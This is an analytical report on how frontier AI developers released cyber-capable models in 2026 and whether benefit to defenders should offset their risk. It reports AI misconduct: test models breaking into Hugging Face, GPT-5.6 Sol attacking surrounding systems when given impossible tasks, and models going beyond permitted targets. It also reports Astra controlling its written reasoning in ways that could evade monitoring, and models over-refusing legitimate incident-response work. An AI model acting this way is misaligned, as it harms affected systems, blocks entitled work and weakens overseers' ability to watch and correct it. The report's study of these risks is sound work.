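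Glasswing is the clearest case of a developer using defender benefit to decide who gets a model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* describes Glasswing as giving vetted users capabilities that Anthropic's public models might block. If Anthropic had been convinced that a general release would help defenders more than attackers, it would have had little cyber-risk reason to limit access to selected firms. The restriction suggests that Anthropic either didn't believe this or wasn't sure enough to act on it.

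Anthropic withheld the entire model, so the public couldn't use it even for ordinary programming and research. But because outsiders couldn't send it requests, Anthropic didn't have to rely on refusals to keep them from the model's most dangerous abilities. An attacker would have had to go through one of the selected firms, for example with a stolen account, or steal the model itself. Five months later, OpenAI released Astra widely but held back particular functions.

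### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

OpenAI expanded its programme for defenders over the summer under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), published on 22 June, announced the full version of a specialist model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and a shift of emphasis from finding flaws to automating repairs. On 10 August, OpenAI divided access into two tiers (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026).

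The tiers differ in which protections they remove. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests, and separate software screens requests and answers. Daybreak Blue turns off much of that screening for approved users of general-purpose models but leaves the trained refusals in place. OpenAI recommends it to most defenders, for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red provides models that OpenAI trained specifically for security research and that refuse much less.

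OpenAI tested its models on a set of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login check. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general-purpose model at the time, completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the new Red model, completed 95.0%. GPT-5.5-Cyber had completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its persistent refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading companies' models.

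OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High but not Critical, although its researchers had used the model to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and more than 400 flaws in a popular operating system's kernel that could give an attacker greater privileges. These findings may not have raised the rating because the researchers took part in the work, and the Critical definition requires a model to work without human intervention. The only reason OpenAI gave was that the model hadn't improved enough on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber before publishing a system card, the safety report that normally accompanies a new model, and promised one later.

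In the same announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry additional risks, from misuse and from the model's own misbehaviour. "Despite these risks", it believed that giving defenders access was crucial. OpenAI thus gave a benefit as its reason for accepting the remaining danger, as benefit-netting requires, but it estimated neither the danger nor the benefit. It also listed controls on access: identity checks, monitoring, restrictions on approved uses, legal attestations and, from 1 September, hardware security keys for individual users.

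### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI warned in August that Astra might be Critical, three days before it introduced the two tiers. At that point it had only a few days of internal results and expert judgement. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and ran more tests before deciding on the rating.

Part of the evidence came from automated benchmarks such as ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8 and the code that fixed each one, then awards credit for each step towards running an attacker's code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting tested. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated because the flaws were old enough to have appeared in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, but recalled a different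 published flaw from 2024 and succeeded with that.

OpenAI therefore built a second set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and found and exploited two zero-days in the process. In another new test, OpenAI asked the models to break out of software similar to what it uses to contain its own AI systems. Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol against one.

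The other part of the evidence came from long trials against real products. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, source code, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model working on parts of the task). Experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and turned them into a working exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then realised that the build Astra had attacked lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked it to attack that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary account to greater privileges on a hardened operating-system kernel within 12 hours.

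Outside testers gave a more mixed picture. Irregular, which evaluates AI systems for offensive ability, ran Astra on 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, one of which let someone without an account read and change any data in a widely used system. Astra also solved nine of ten longer attack scenarios at least once, while its predecessor solved six. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

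This matters because the Critical definition concerns many hardened targets. OpenAI's own trials produced exploits for hardened software, but the two it describes cover one browser and one kernel. OpenAI may have given Astra more time or subagent help than Irregular did, and it doesn't explain the difference. A sceptic could reasonably think Astra was near the Critical threshold and OpenAI rounded up. Overrating a model is safer than underrating it, since a Critical rating brings stronger safeguards.

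### How OpenAI protected Astra

OpenAI set out to prevent severe harm from malicious users turning Astra against well-protected systems, and from Astra attacking something without authorisation. For misuse, OpenAI studied three scenarios: an exploit that spreads itself through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. Ransomware at a small clinic, for example, falls outside these scenarios, so defenders' everyday gains would do little to lower the risk OpenAI was assessing unless they protected the systems in the three scenarios.

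The model's refusals are the first layer of protection. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber requests in a set of prompts written to trick models, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. The test also left out the other layers, so the 8.5% that Astra didn't refuse isn't the share of attacks that would succeed against the finished product.

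Those other layers include classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and pause an answer that looks harmful until a separate check examines it. Another system scans whole conversations. OpenAI gives accounts that look risky a version of Astra that refuses most dual-use security work, and it can ban the worst offenders.

OpenAI then tried to break its own protections. It replayed old jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules), and none produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench. It also found new ones that got the model to help with exploits, so it added defences and kept testing. Four private organisations also looked for jailbreaks. They had more information than an ordinary user about which defence had stopped them, but none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for seriousness. These results are good evidence that misuse had become difficult,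 but they don't rule it out. OpenAI itself thinks any model of this type probably has some jailbreaks that can unlock many kinds of request.

The evidence about Astra's own behaviour is mixed. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model given an almost impossible hacking task would attack the surrounding systems instead. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, and that Astra never did. But OpenAI monitors Astra by reading the reasoning the model writes before acting, and Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling that text.

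The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, confirmed this. It told models to write their reasoning under a set constraint, and Astra complied in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute concluded that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute had limited time and didn't test whether Astra would do so.

Defender benefit is only weakly relevant to this part of the risk. A hospital that patches its servers is safer from both criminals and an out-of-control model, but those patches don't restore OpenAI's ability to see what its own model is doing.

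### Who got Astra, and on what grounds

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and described it as the most capable model it had broadly deployed. The general version has the full safeguards. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that this version refuses more advanced security tasks, including writing a proof-of-concept exploit, code that demonstrates a flaw is real. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the strongest cyber features would go only to a small group of testers. OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders through Daybreak Blue.

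OpenAI published figures on how much these safeguards restrict defenders. Astra completed 2.4% of test requests for a proof-of-concept exploit with ordinary access and 92% with Blue access. For authorised penetration testing, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. With Blue access, Astra also completed every test task in finding, analysing and patching flaws, but only 3.5% of the most advanced requests, the kind that Red models are trained to fulfil.

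These percentages measure whether the model will do the work, not whether anyone becomes safer. Still, they are a rare published measure of the trade-off between helping defenders and limiting attackers. An unvetted maintainer who asks Astra for an exploit to show that a flaw is urgent will almost never get one. OpenAI gave up that benefit because an attacker could use the same code.

OpenAI's stated reason for the release was the strength of its safeguards, as its framework requires. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the seven most important things to know about the safety of the launch. They concern Astra's abilities, its resistance to jailbreaks, its alignment and the monitoring of its behaviour, and include the fact that its reasoning has become harder to monitor. Benefit to defenders is not one of the seven. OpenAI says an internal report on the safeguards informed the Safety Advisory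 Group's recommendation and the leadership's conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient. It published only a summary of the report because some details might help attackers.

OpenAI discussed defenders at every stage. In its August warning, it said that cyber-capable models should help defenders find flaws before attackers do, and it made a similar point in the system card about the need for speed. But OpenAI presented these points as reasons to widen access later, and its case for the September launch would hold without them.

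OpenAI also rated two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as High when it released them on 22 September, and gave them the same safeguards as their predecessors. The High rating had been new in February, but by September it was a routine part of product launches.

### GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised security research, to some Daybreak Red customers and rated it Critical. The rating is unsurprising because Astra had already reached that level and OpenAI had trained the new model to be better at the same work and to refuse less of it. ANI's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) relays test results in which the new model scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a benchmark for turning known flaws into working exploits, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. In a test of remote attacks, it completed 95%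 of the tasks, while Astra with Blue access refused all of them.

GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and wrote working exploits for 948 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 166 with the same testing system. According to NDTV, 588 of the 948 were previously unknown. OpenAI's researchers also used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classified as high severity.

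OpenAI presented these findings as a benefit to defenders. It sent Mozilla evidence, tests and proposed patches, and it reported 304 critical flaws to the Linux maintainers with candidate fixes. Reports conflict on whether all the flaws were then patched. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays a CyberScoop report that the owners had patched them all, but ANI reported that work on other Linux fixes was still in progress, which fits OpenAI's own numbers better.

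The same results can support the opposite conclusion, because a tool that produces 948 kernel exploits for OpenAI's researchers could also produce them for someone who steals a customer's account. OpenAI responded by adding monitoring specific to cyber work, checks that the model's actions match what the user is authorised to do, and limits on requests that could severely damage critical infrastructure. By default, programs that use the model must connect from approved networks.

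GPT-6 Cyber also seems better at staying within its instructions. In OpenAI's tests without the product's safety instructions, it went beyond the permitted targets in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. This is reassuring about the model's own errors, but it doesn't address the risk that a customer falsely describes someone else's network as a permitted target.

Little outside evidence was available at launch. International Business Times noted that independent verification remained limited and that most of the figures came from OpenAI. The main exception is Mozilla's judgement of the Firefox flaws. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, also tested Daybreak Red models in a mock power plant, but it is a partner of OpenAI. GPT-6 Cyber found two previously unknown flaws in software that engineers use to manage protective relays, the devices that control when a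 circuit breaker trips. The flaws could have exposed the relays' settings. OpenAI refined the model's safeguards after this test.

OpenAI planned to extend GPT-6 Cyber to every approved Red customer within weeks, and it opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to all of them on the same day. It also committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for organisations such as local governments, community banks and operators of critical infrastructure. Well-funded security teams tend to get the best tools first, which weakens the case for defender benefit, and the subsidy addresses this problem.

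### Was the benefit subtracted from the risk?

One way to separate a developer's reasons for releasing a model from its advocacy is to delete every sentence about defenders and check whether the remaining argument still supports release.

OpenAI claimed that it had applied the safeguards appropriate to the ratings of GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra, and for Astra it said explicitly that they were enough. If that claim is true, each release is acceptable under OpenAI's rules even if no defender ever uses the model. Benefits to defenders would not make up for inadequate safeguards, because OpenAI never argued that they would.

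The argument doesn't hold for GPT-6 Cyber, because a developer would have no reason to train a model to write exploits more readily and then give it to customers unless it expected them to do some good with it. The same is true of GPT-5.6-Cyber, and largely true of Glasswing. In these cases defender benefit is the reason for granting access, and the developer relies on vetting and monitoring to keep the risk tolerable. OpenAI and Anthropic weighed benefit against risk, though without numbers. This is not quite benefit-netting, because they didn't claim that defenders' gains would cancel out whatever harm got past the vetting.

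The benefit to defenders is hard to separate from the protection against misuse because both depend on the same people. OpenAI regards a vetted security team as unlikely to misuse GPT-6 Cyber, and expects the same team to find and fix flaws with it. Evidence that the team does useful work may then make it look trustworthy, even though a team with an excellent record can still have its account stolen. OpenAI treats this as a serious possibility, and its threat analysis for Astra includes trusted users whose accounts are compromised or who work outside their approved scope.

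The deletion test is also limited because it examines only the published argument. Defender benefit may have influenced how strict the public safeguards were, as it apparently did when OpenAI planned for its first High model. For Astra, that influence seems to have been weak at launch, because OpenAI accepted more friction than it wanted. But the company intends to reduce that friction. Each time it relaxes a filter, more risk will remain, and it will have to say either that the remaining risk is still small enough or that defenders' gains justify the increase. These later adjustments, which tend to attract less attention than a launch, are therefore the place to look for benefit-netting.

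### How tiered access keeps benefit out of the public decision

Suppose a developer sells a heavily restricted model to the public and gives 500 vetted organisations a version with few restrictions. Each year, attackers who get past the public version's safeguards cause three additional break-ins, and stolen accounts for the vetted version lead to two more. The vetted organisations use their version to prevent 15, so the two releases together reduce break-ins by ten a year.

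The 15 prevented break-ins do not justify the public release, because the vetted organisations could have prevented them even if the developer had never sold the model to anyone else. The public release still adds three break-ins. To defend it, the developer has to argue that three is acceptable or point to benefits that come from public access itself.

OpenAI maintained this separation in its argument for Astra. It justified the general version by citing its safeguards and made claims about benefits to defenders only for the restricted tiers. However, someone reading both arguments in one announcement could easily conclude that the benefits of the restricted tiers offset the risks of the general version.

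Access tiers can also make the public version safer. When safeguards block a security researcher, the developer can vet the researcher and grant them access instead of loosening the safeguards for everyone. OpenAI says it is expanding trusted access because its automated enforcement is a coarse tool that may catch valuable defensive work.

Tiered access works only while the tiers remain distinct. Astra's public and Blue versions are the same model with different protections, so a sufficiently good jailbreak could give a member of the public much of what OpenAI reserves for vetted customers. Anthropic avoided that problem by keeping Mythos Preview from the public entirely, but this also denied the public all the model's other uses.

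Vetting users also gets harder as a program grows. The Vanguard USA reports OpenAI's statement that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, and OpenAI's subsidies should bring in many more. A developer can easily check a few dozen firms, but with tens of thousands of users, some accounts will almost certainly fall into the wrong hands. Saying that the customers are trusted then becomes a statistical claim about how many accounts do. At some size, the developer would need to estimate harm and benefit across the whole tier, much as it would for a public release. OpenAI hasn't said what that size is.

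Some security researchers are pressing for looser terms. They say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA, which cites TechCrunch. Their argument concerns marginal risk as well as benefit, because if attackers already have an unrestricted tool, refusing defenders mostly hurts defenders. The argument is strong only to the extent that the open models can do what Astra can.

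The table sets out the four decisions. The last column gives the role that defender benefit played in the developer's case for release.

| Model and date | Rating | Who got access | Main protection | Role of defender benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February | High, as a precaution | The public, with extra abilities for vetted users through Trusted Access for Cyber | Refusals, monitoring and identity checks | Not subtracted; a reason for the vetted programme and for not making filters too strict |
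| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Not on OpenAI's scale | Selected firms through Project Glasswing | Withholding the model from the public | The reason for giving those firms access |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Critical | The public, with the strongest cyber functions reserved at first for a small group of testers | Refusals, classifiers and monitoring of users and model | Not subtracted; OpenAI claimed that safeguards had reduced the risk enough |
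| GPT-6 Cyber, November | Critical | Some Daybreak Red customers, then all approved ones | Vetting, monitoring and limits on targets | The reason for access, weighed against risk without an estimate of either |

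## Should defender benefit count when a model's cyber risk is judged?

OpenAI and Anthropic used defenders' needs to decide who should get their strongest cyber models, but neither company quantified the benefit to defenders. Some people think this undercounts defenders. If a model does more to repair software than to break it, a developer that considers only the harm may withhold a model that would have made people safer. Others think developers should leave defenders out of the judgement, because attackers and defenders turn the same ability into results at different speeds.

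The two camps mostly agree about what the models can do, but they disagree about how soon attackers will have equally good tools, how quickly vulnerable machines are patched, and whether gains to one group can make up for losses to another.

### Attack and defence use the same skills

An AI system that can break into a company's network unaided is dangerous in a criminal's hands, but the company can also run it against itself as a penetration test, a staged attack that shows where its defences fail. Writing malware and analysing it require much the same knowledge. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, a policy plan from April 2026, starts from this overlap. The simplest argument for counting defender benefit is that the overlap makes a high score on an attack benchmark a rough sign of usefulness to defenders too, so a developer shouldn't treat it purely as bad news.

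But attackers and defenders with equal skill don't get equal results. Attackers need an exploit to work on only one machine worth breaking into, while defenders have to fix every machine that has the flaw. Some skills also favour one side. Staying hidden after a break-in mostly helps intruders, spotting an intruder mostly helps defenders, and a model may be much better at one than the other. The overlap shows that a powerful model has some defensive value, but not whether that value outweighs the danger.

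### Defenders whom safeguards turn away

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they left a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to reconstruct the attack with leading commercial models. The requests contained real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Fortune (2026) named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, ran it on its own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

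Sherman (2026) used the case in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* to argue that restrictions can harm defenders in ways nobody notices until an attack is under way. If the US had banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would have had only the American ones that refused to help. Sherman wants policymakers to stop assuming that American models are useful for defence and to test them on benchmarks that working security staff help design.

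Governments can also cut off defenders' access to models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a US directive of June 2026 that required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, and it responded by switching both models off for all its customers. Companies and public bodies in countries allied to the US had no notice that this was coming.

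The best reply is that these defenders needed a way through the safeguards, and that removing the safeguards for everyone would have been a poor way to provide it. Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, makes this point in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, faulting the leading providers for offering legitimate incident responders no verified path. That is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had been vetting security workers through Trusted Access for Cyber since February, but a company that discovers a break-in over a weekend has little time to wait for approval. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures, and advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own computers before an incident.

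Hugging Face also complained that usage policies bound its own staff but not the attacker. It wrote this before OpenAI came forward, and the attacker turned out to be a set of models that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards. The case therefore doesn't show a criminal evading restrictions that stopped only honest users.

It does show that refusals harm people, and a developer could vet in advance most of the people it brings to mind. Vetting is less help to a volunteer who maintains a small free software project, or to a hospital in a country whose access Washington has suspended. Their needs are the best argument for keeping some defensive ability in the public version of a model.

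### The defender's window

The most influential argument for counting defender benefit is that defenders have limited time. In its April plan, OpenAI argued that advanced cyber ability will almost certainly spread around the world as competitors adapt and open alternatives improve. Because "attackers will not wait," it said, democracies should use their temporary lead to repair what they can before others catch up. Even mid-tier models give criminals a practical advantage.

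OpenAI did not conclude that everyone should have everything. It rejected unrestricted release as well as confining the strongest models to a few organisations, and proposed "controlled acceleration", which means giving vetted defenders at many levels access quickly, with stronger controls on stronger tools. (OpenAI also sells the access it recommends.)

Expected diffusion affects both the harm and the benefit of a release. Suppose a new model would help criminals break into ten additional companies a year, and an equally capable open-weight model will appear in six months. Releasing the new model today then adds about five break-ins, because after six months the criminals would have the ability anyway. But the defenders' head start also lasts only six months. If the lag shrinks to three months, both the added harm and the head start halve. A short lag is therefore a reason to hurry, but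 it doesn't settle whether defenders or attackers would gain more from hurrying.

Unless the public version's safeguards hold, a general release lets attackers use the model from the first day, so defenders lose the head start the release was meant to give them. Release may even shorten the time before rivals catch up, since they can train their own models on a stronger model's outputs, as Meserole warned Congress. The developer would then have helped cause the spread of capabilities that it cites to justify the release.

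### How far behind are open-weight models?

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measured the lag on 70 short tasks that ranged from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older.

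AISI also ran the models on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. AISI estimated the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

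Safeguards hardly hindered these tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. GuidePoint Security, whose consultant Jason Baker spoke to Axios in June, found people on Russian-language forums already discussing how easy it was to get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. However, many of the AI-written exploits that researchers had seen in real attacks were still poor.

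AISI's figure measures the lag behind models from the winter of 2025–26. The institute warned that it doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which produced some of the largest jumps it had seen. Its next test, conducted jointly with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), supported that caution. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed significantly below the latest closed models. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while The Decoder gives an average of 76.2% for the leading US models. Woodward and Rogoyski add that Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, running its own code, which matters most to an attacker. The best closed models reached it on about 20 of the benchmark's 41 flaws.

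Yet Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. So open-weight models are fairly close behind closed ones at working through a weakly defended network, but much further behind at building a new exploit for well-defended software.

Two reports fit this pattern. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. In November, the evaluation company Vals tested models on two simulated company networks. According to Mediafax, a Romanian news agency relaying a WIRED report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with Daybreak access met about 81% of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model 73%. In the harder network, where the models had to break into one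 company to reach another, GPT-6 Sol met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek met 21.

An attempt with DeepSeek cost $2–3 in processing, compared with $17–46 for GPT-6 Sol. Cheap attempts help attackers who can try thousands of targets, but Rayan Krishnan, the head of Vals, pointed out that they also help companies test their own networks. The evidence is limited because the test covered only two simulated networks, and GPT-6 Sol is not OpenAI's strongest cyber model.

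Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports an even better result for open-weight models. The Israeli security firm A Security planted 14 flaws in each of several web applications, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them per run. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the closed models tested, found 86%. The firm was testing its own system, on flaws it already knew a tool could find. DeepSeek also went outside its assigned work more than the other models did, which is a bigger problem for a defender with permission to test one system than for a criminal.

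Meanwhile the closed models kept improving. On 1 December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had hardened without planting a route for the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the research part of the network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's main model months earlier, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The reported results include no open-weight model.

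If the four-to-seven-month lag held for Astra, an open-weight equal would arrive between January and April 2027. It could take longer, given how far Kimi K3 was behind on exploits. Federal agencies had to patch Copy Fail within 44 days of the fix, so even four months is long enough for well-run organisations to make many repairs, though much too short to replace an old control system at a water plant. The lag is therefore a good reason to get the strongest models to capable defenders quickly. But nobody has shown that attackers already have Astra's equal, so these figures don't support the claim that releasing a model like it without restrictions adds nothing to attackers' abilities.

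### When heavy investment favours the defender

Even if attackers and defenders both improve, defenders may eventually gain the advantage. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses a small mathematical model of the search for zero-days to show how this could happen.

Suppose a piece of software contains N flaws. Over some period, attackers find A of them. Everyone with an interest in repairing the software counts as a single defender, who finds D of them. Both sides search at random and independently, so the chance that the defender has missed any particular flaw is (N − D) / N. Multiplying that chance by the number of flaws the attackers have found gives the number of zero-days they can expect to hold:

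expected zero-days = A × (N − D) / N

The formula applies until one side has found every flaw. If software has 100 flaws and each side finds ten, the attackers hold nine zero-days, because the defender has probably found only one of the attackers' ten. If each side finds 50, the attackers hold 25. At 90 each they are back to nine, and at 100 each they hold none. Growth in both sides' abilities therefore helps attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and helps defenders after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

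They compare finding flaws to building a border wall. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because invaders go round it, so building the second half is worth far more than twice as much as building the first. Similarly, the defender's early finds leave attackers plenty of other flaws to use, while the last finds close the remaining gaps.

They also set out four conditions that are together enough to produce the pattern. Fully defending any one point must stop an attack there, and enough investment must let the defender cover every point. At lower levels of investment, some gap must remain, and a single gap must be enough for the attacker to achieve something. The theory therefore already includes the fact that critics of benefit-netting cite most often, that attackers need only one way in. Defence wins in the long run because enough investment closes every gap. Where the defender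 can't cover every point, as Garfinkel and Dafoe think is likely for ships defending themselves against missiles, more investment on both sides keeps helping the attacker.

People sometimes cite the theory as a reason for releasing powerful models, but its implications depend on who gets the models. The table applies the formula to software with 100 flaws, using two invented starting points.

| Before the release | After a general release | After a release to defenders only |
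|---|---|---|
| Each side finds 20: attackers hold 16 zero-days | Each side finds 40: attackers hold 24 | Defenders find 40, attackers 20: attackers hold 12 |
| Each side finds 60: attackers hold 24 | Each side finds 90: attackers hold 9 | Defenders find 90, attackers 60: attackers hold 6 |

A general release makes things worse in the first row and better in the second. A release to defenders alone helps in both, because raising D while A stays the same always lowers the result. Leaks reduce this gain, and in the first row it disappears if stolen accounts and jailbreaks raise the attackers' finds from 20 to about 27.

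Nobody knows which row describes real software, because nobody knows how many flaws remain undiscovered. Skilled people have searched the Linux kernel for flaws for decades, yet GPT-6 Cyber exploited hundreds that were still unknown. This suggests that defenders had many flaws left to find at the start of 2026.

The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defenders' searches achieve little, because an attacker is unlikely to rediscover a flaw that a defender has found. If he is right, greater investment by both sides strongly favours attackers. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, his argument holds at low levels of investment, and they note that the most thorough study of rediscovery supports his claim but does not settle it. But they argue that as each side comes closer to finding every flaw, the flaws they find must overlap more and more.

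Modern tools may produce that overlap earlier. If attackers and defenders run similar AI models over the same code, the models may find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe found that this correlation favours the defender. They judged the short-term effect of automation ambiguous because the scaling favours the attacker while the correlation may favour the defender.

Two of the model's simplifications are harder to accept. One is that nobody adds new flaws during the search. Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledge that in the long run defenders must find flaws faster than programmers create them. AI now writes a great deal of new code, and *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites experts who warn that AI introduces vulnerabilities in over 10% of the code it generates.

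In the model, a flaw also becomes useless to attackers as soon as a defender finds it. The theory describes the race to find flaws well, but it leaves out the delay before repairs reach real machines. Attackers exploited Copy Fail during that delay.

### One unpatched machine is enough

This delay is the main reason for judging a model by its capability alone. CSIS expects a period of severe vulnerability before AI-based defences are widely in place, when attackers could move faster than defenders can respond under their existing procedures. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the immediate problem may be that frontier models find flaws faster than organisations can fix them. OpenAI lists inconsistent patching and systems too old to receive updates among the weaknesses attackers already exploit. If repairs are the bottleneck, a tool that finds flaws faster adds to defenders' backlog of repairs,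 while attackers can use those flaws the same day.

Defenders can still catch an attacker who gets in through an unpatched machine. In AISI's simulated corporate network, the attacker needed a series of further steps to get from the first foothold to the goal, and in a real network each step is a chance to notice the intruder. Woodward and Rogoyski found that the AI-assisted campaigns seen by August 2026 relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and concluded that AI didn't yet create access where basic security was sound. On this view, a new model poses little threat to organisations that do the basics well.

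The Zero Energy results weaken that reassurance. The network had separate administrative zones, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its machines, and Astra still got through by researching the systems and devising new techniques. But AISI's caveats are substantial. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, one important Windows protection was off, and the models' safeguards were disabled. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Good basic security probably still stops most attackers, though it is less reliable than it was in the summer.

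Finding flaws can still help defenders, but the benefit depends on what happens after discovery, so a developer that wants to measure it has to count repairs on real machines. In a vetted programme, the developer can choose members who control the repair, such as the maker of a browser that updates itself on hundreds of millions of devices. With a general release, the developer can't choose the users, and many of them will learn about flaws in systems they can't fix.

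### Rare catastrophes and everyday gains

Even a correct count of repairs might not settle the matter, because cyber losses vary widely in size. Suppose a release would prevent 2,000 ordinary break-ins a year that cost $500,000 each, saving $1 billion, but would also add a one-in-100 chance each year of an attack that costs $300 billion. The expected loss from that attack is $3 billion a year, so the release would do more harm than good even on a simple sum. If the added chance is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $300 million, well below the saving. Nobody has the data to distinguish between these two probabilities.

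Some opponents of netting would reject the release even in the second case. A clinic that suffers an ordinary break-in can usually recover, with help from insurers and from neighbours whose systems still work. An attack that shuts down power, payments and hospitals at once leaves few people able to help, and money saved on thousands of earlier incidents doesn't bring back those who die. Safety frameworks seem to reflect this view by defining severe harm as a single very large disaster. Garfinkel and Dafoe's theory doesn't address this objection, because it counts zero-days without regard to the systems they affect, so a flaw in a photo viewer counts as much as one in a power station's control software.

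But withholding a model can also lead to a catastrophe. If developers keep a strong cyber model from every defender, and a hostile state then builds its own or steals theirs, the defenders will be unprepared for the attack. Some analysts call this an offensive overhang. Repairs to critical systems reduce the chance of disaster as directly as refusals do, and they work against every attacker, whichever model they use.

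The objection therefore applies only to defender benefits that don't reduce the catastrophic risk itself. Preventing ransomware at a thousand small firms doesn't make an attack on the international payments system any less likely, so it shouldn't offset the risk of one. But repairing the software that runs the payments system does reduce that risk, and a developer could count the reduction if it had evidence that the repair had reached the systems in use.

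### Who gains and who loses

Even when the total benefit to defenders exceeds the total harm, the benefit and the harm can fall on different people. Anthropic's first partners in Project Glasswing included Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, and Chinese firms couldn't join, according to a post that Mediafax reproduces. These companies already had some of the best security teams in the world. OpenAI concedes that many smaller hospitals, school districts and water utilities lack the capacity to run such models themselves. CSIS names small businesses, volunteer-run software projects and local utilities as especially vulnerable. If the capability leaks, attackers can use it against these organisations, which gained the least from its defensive use.

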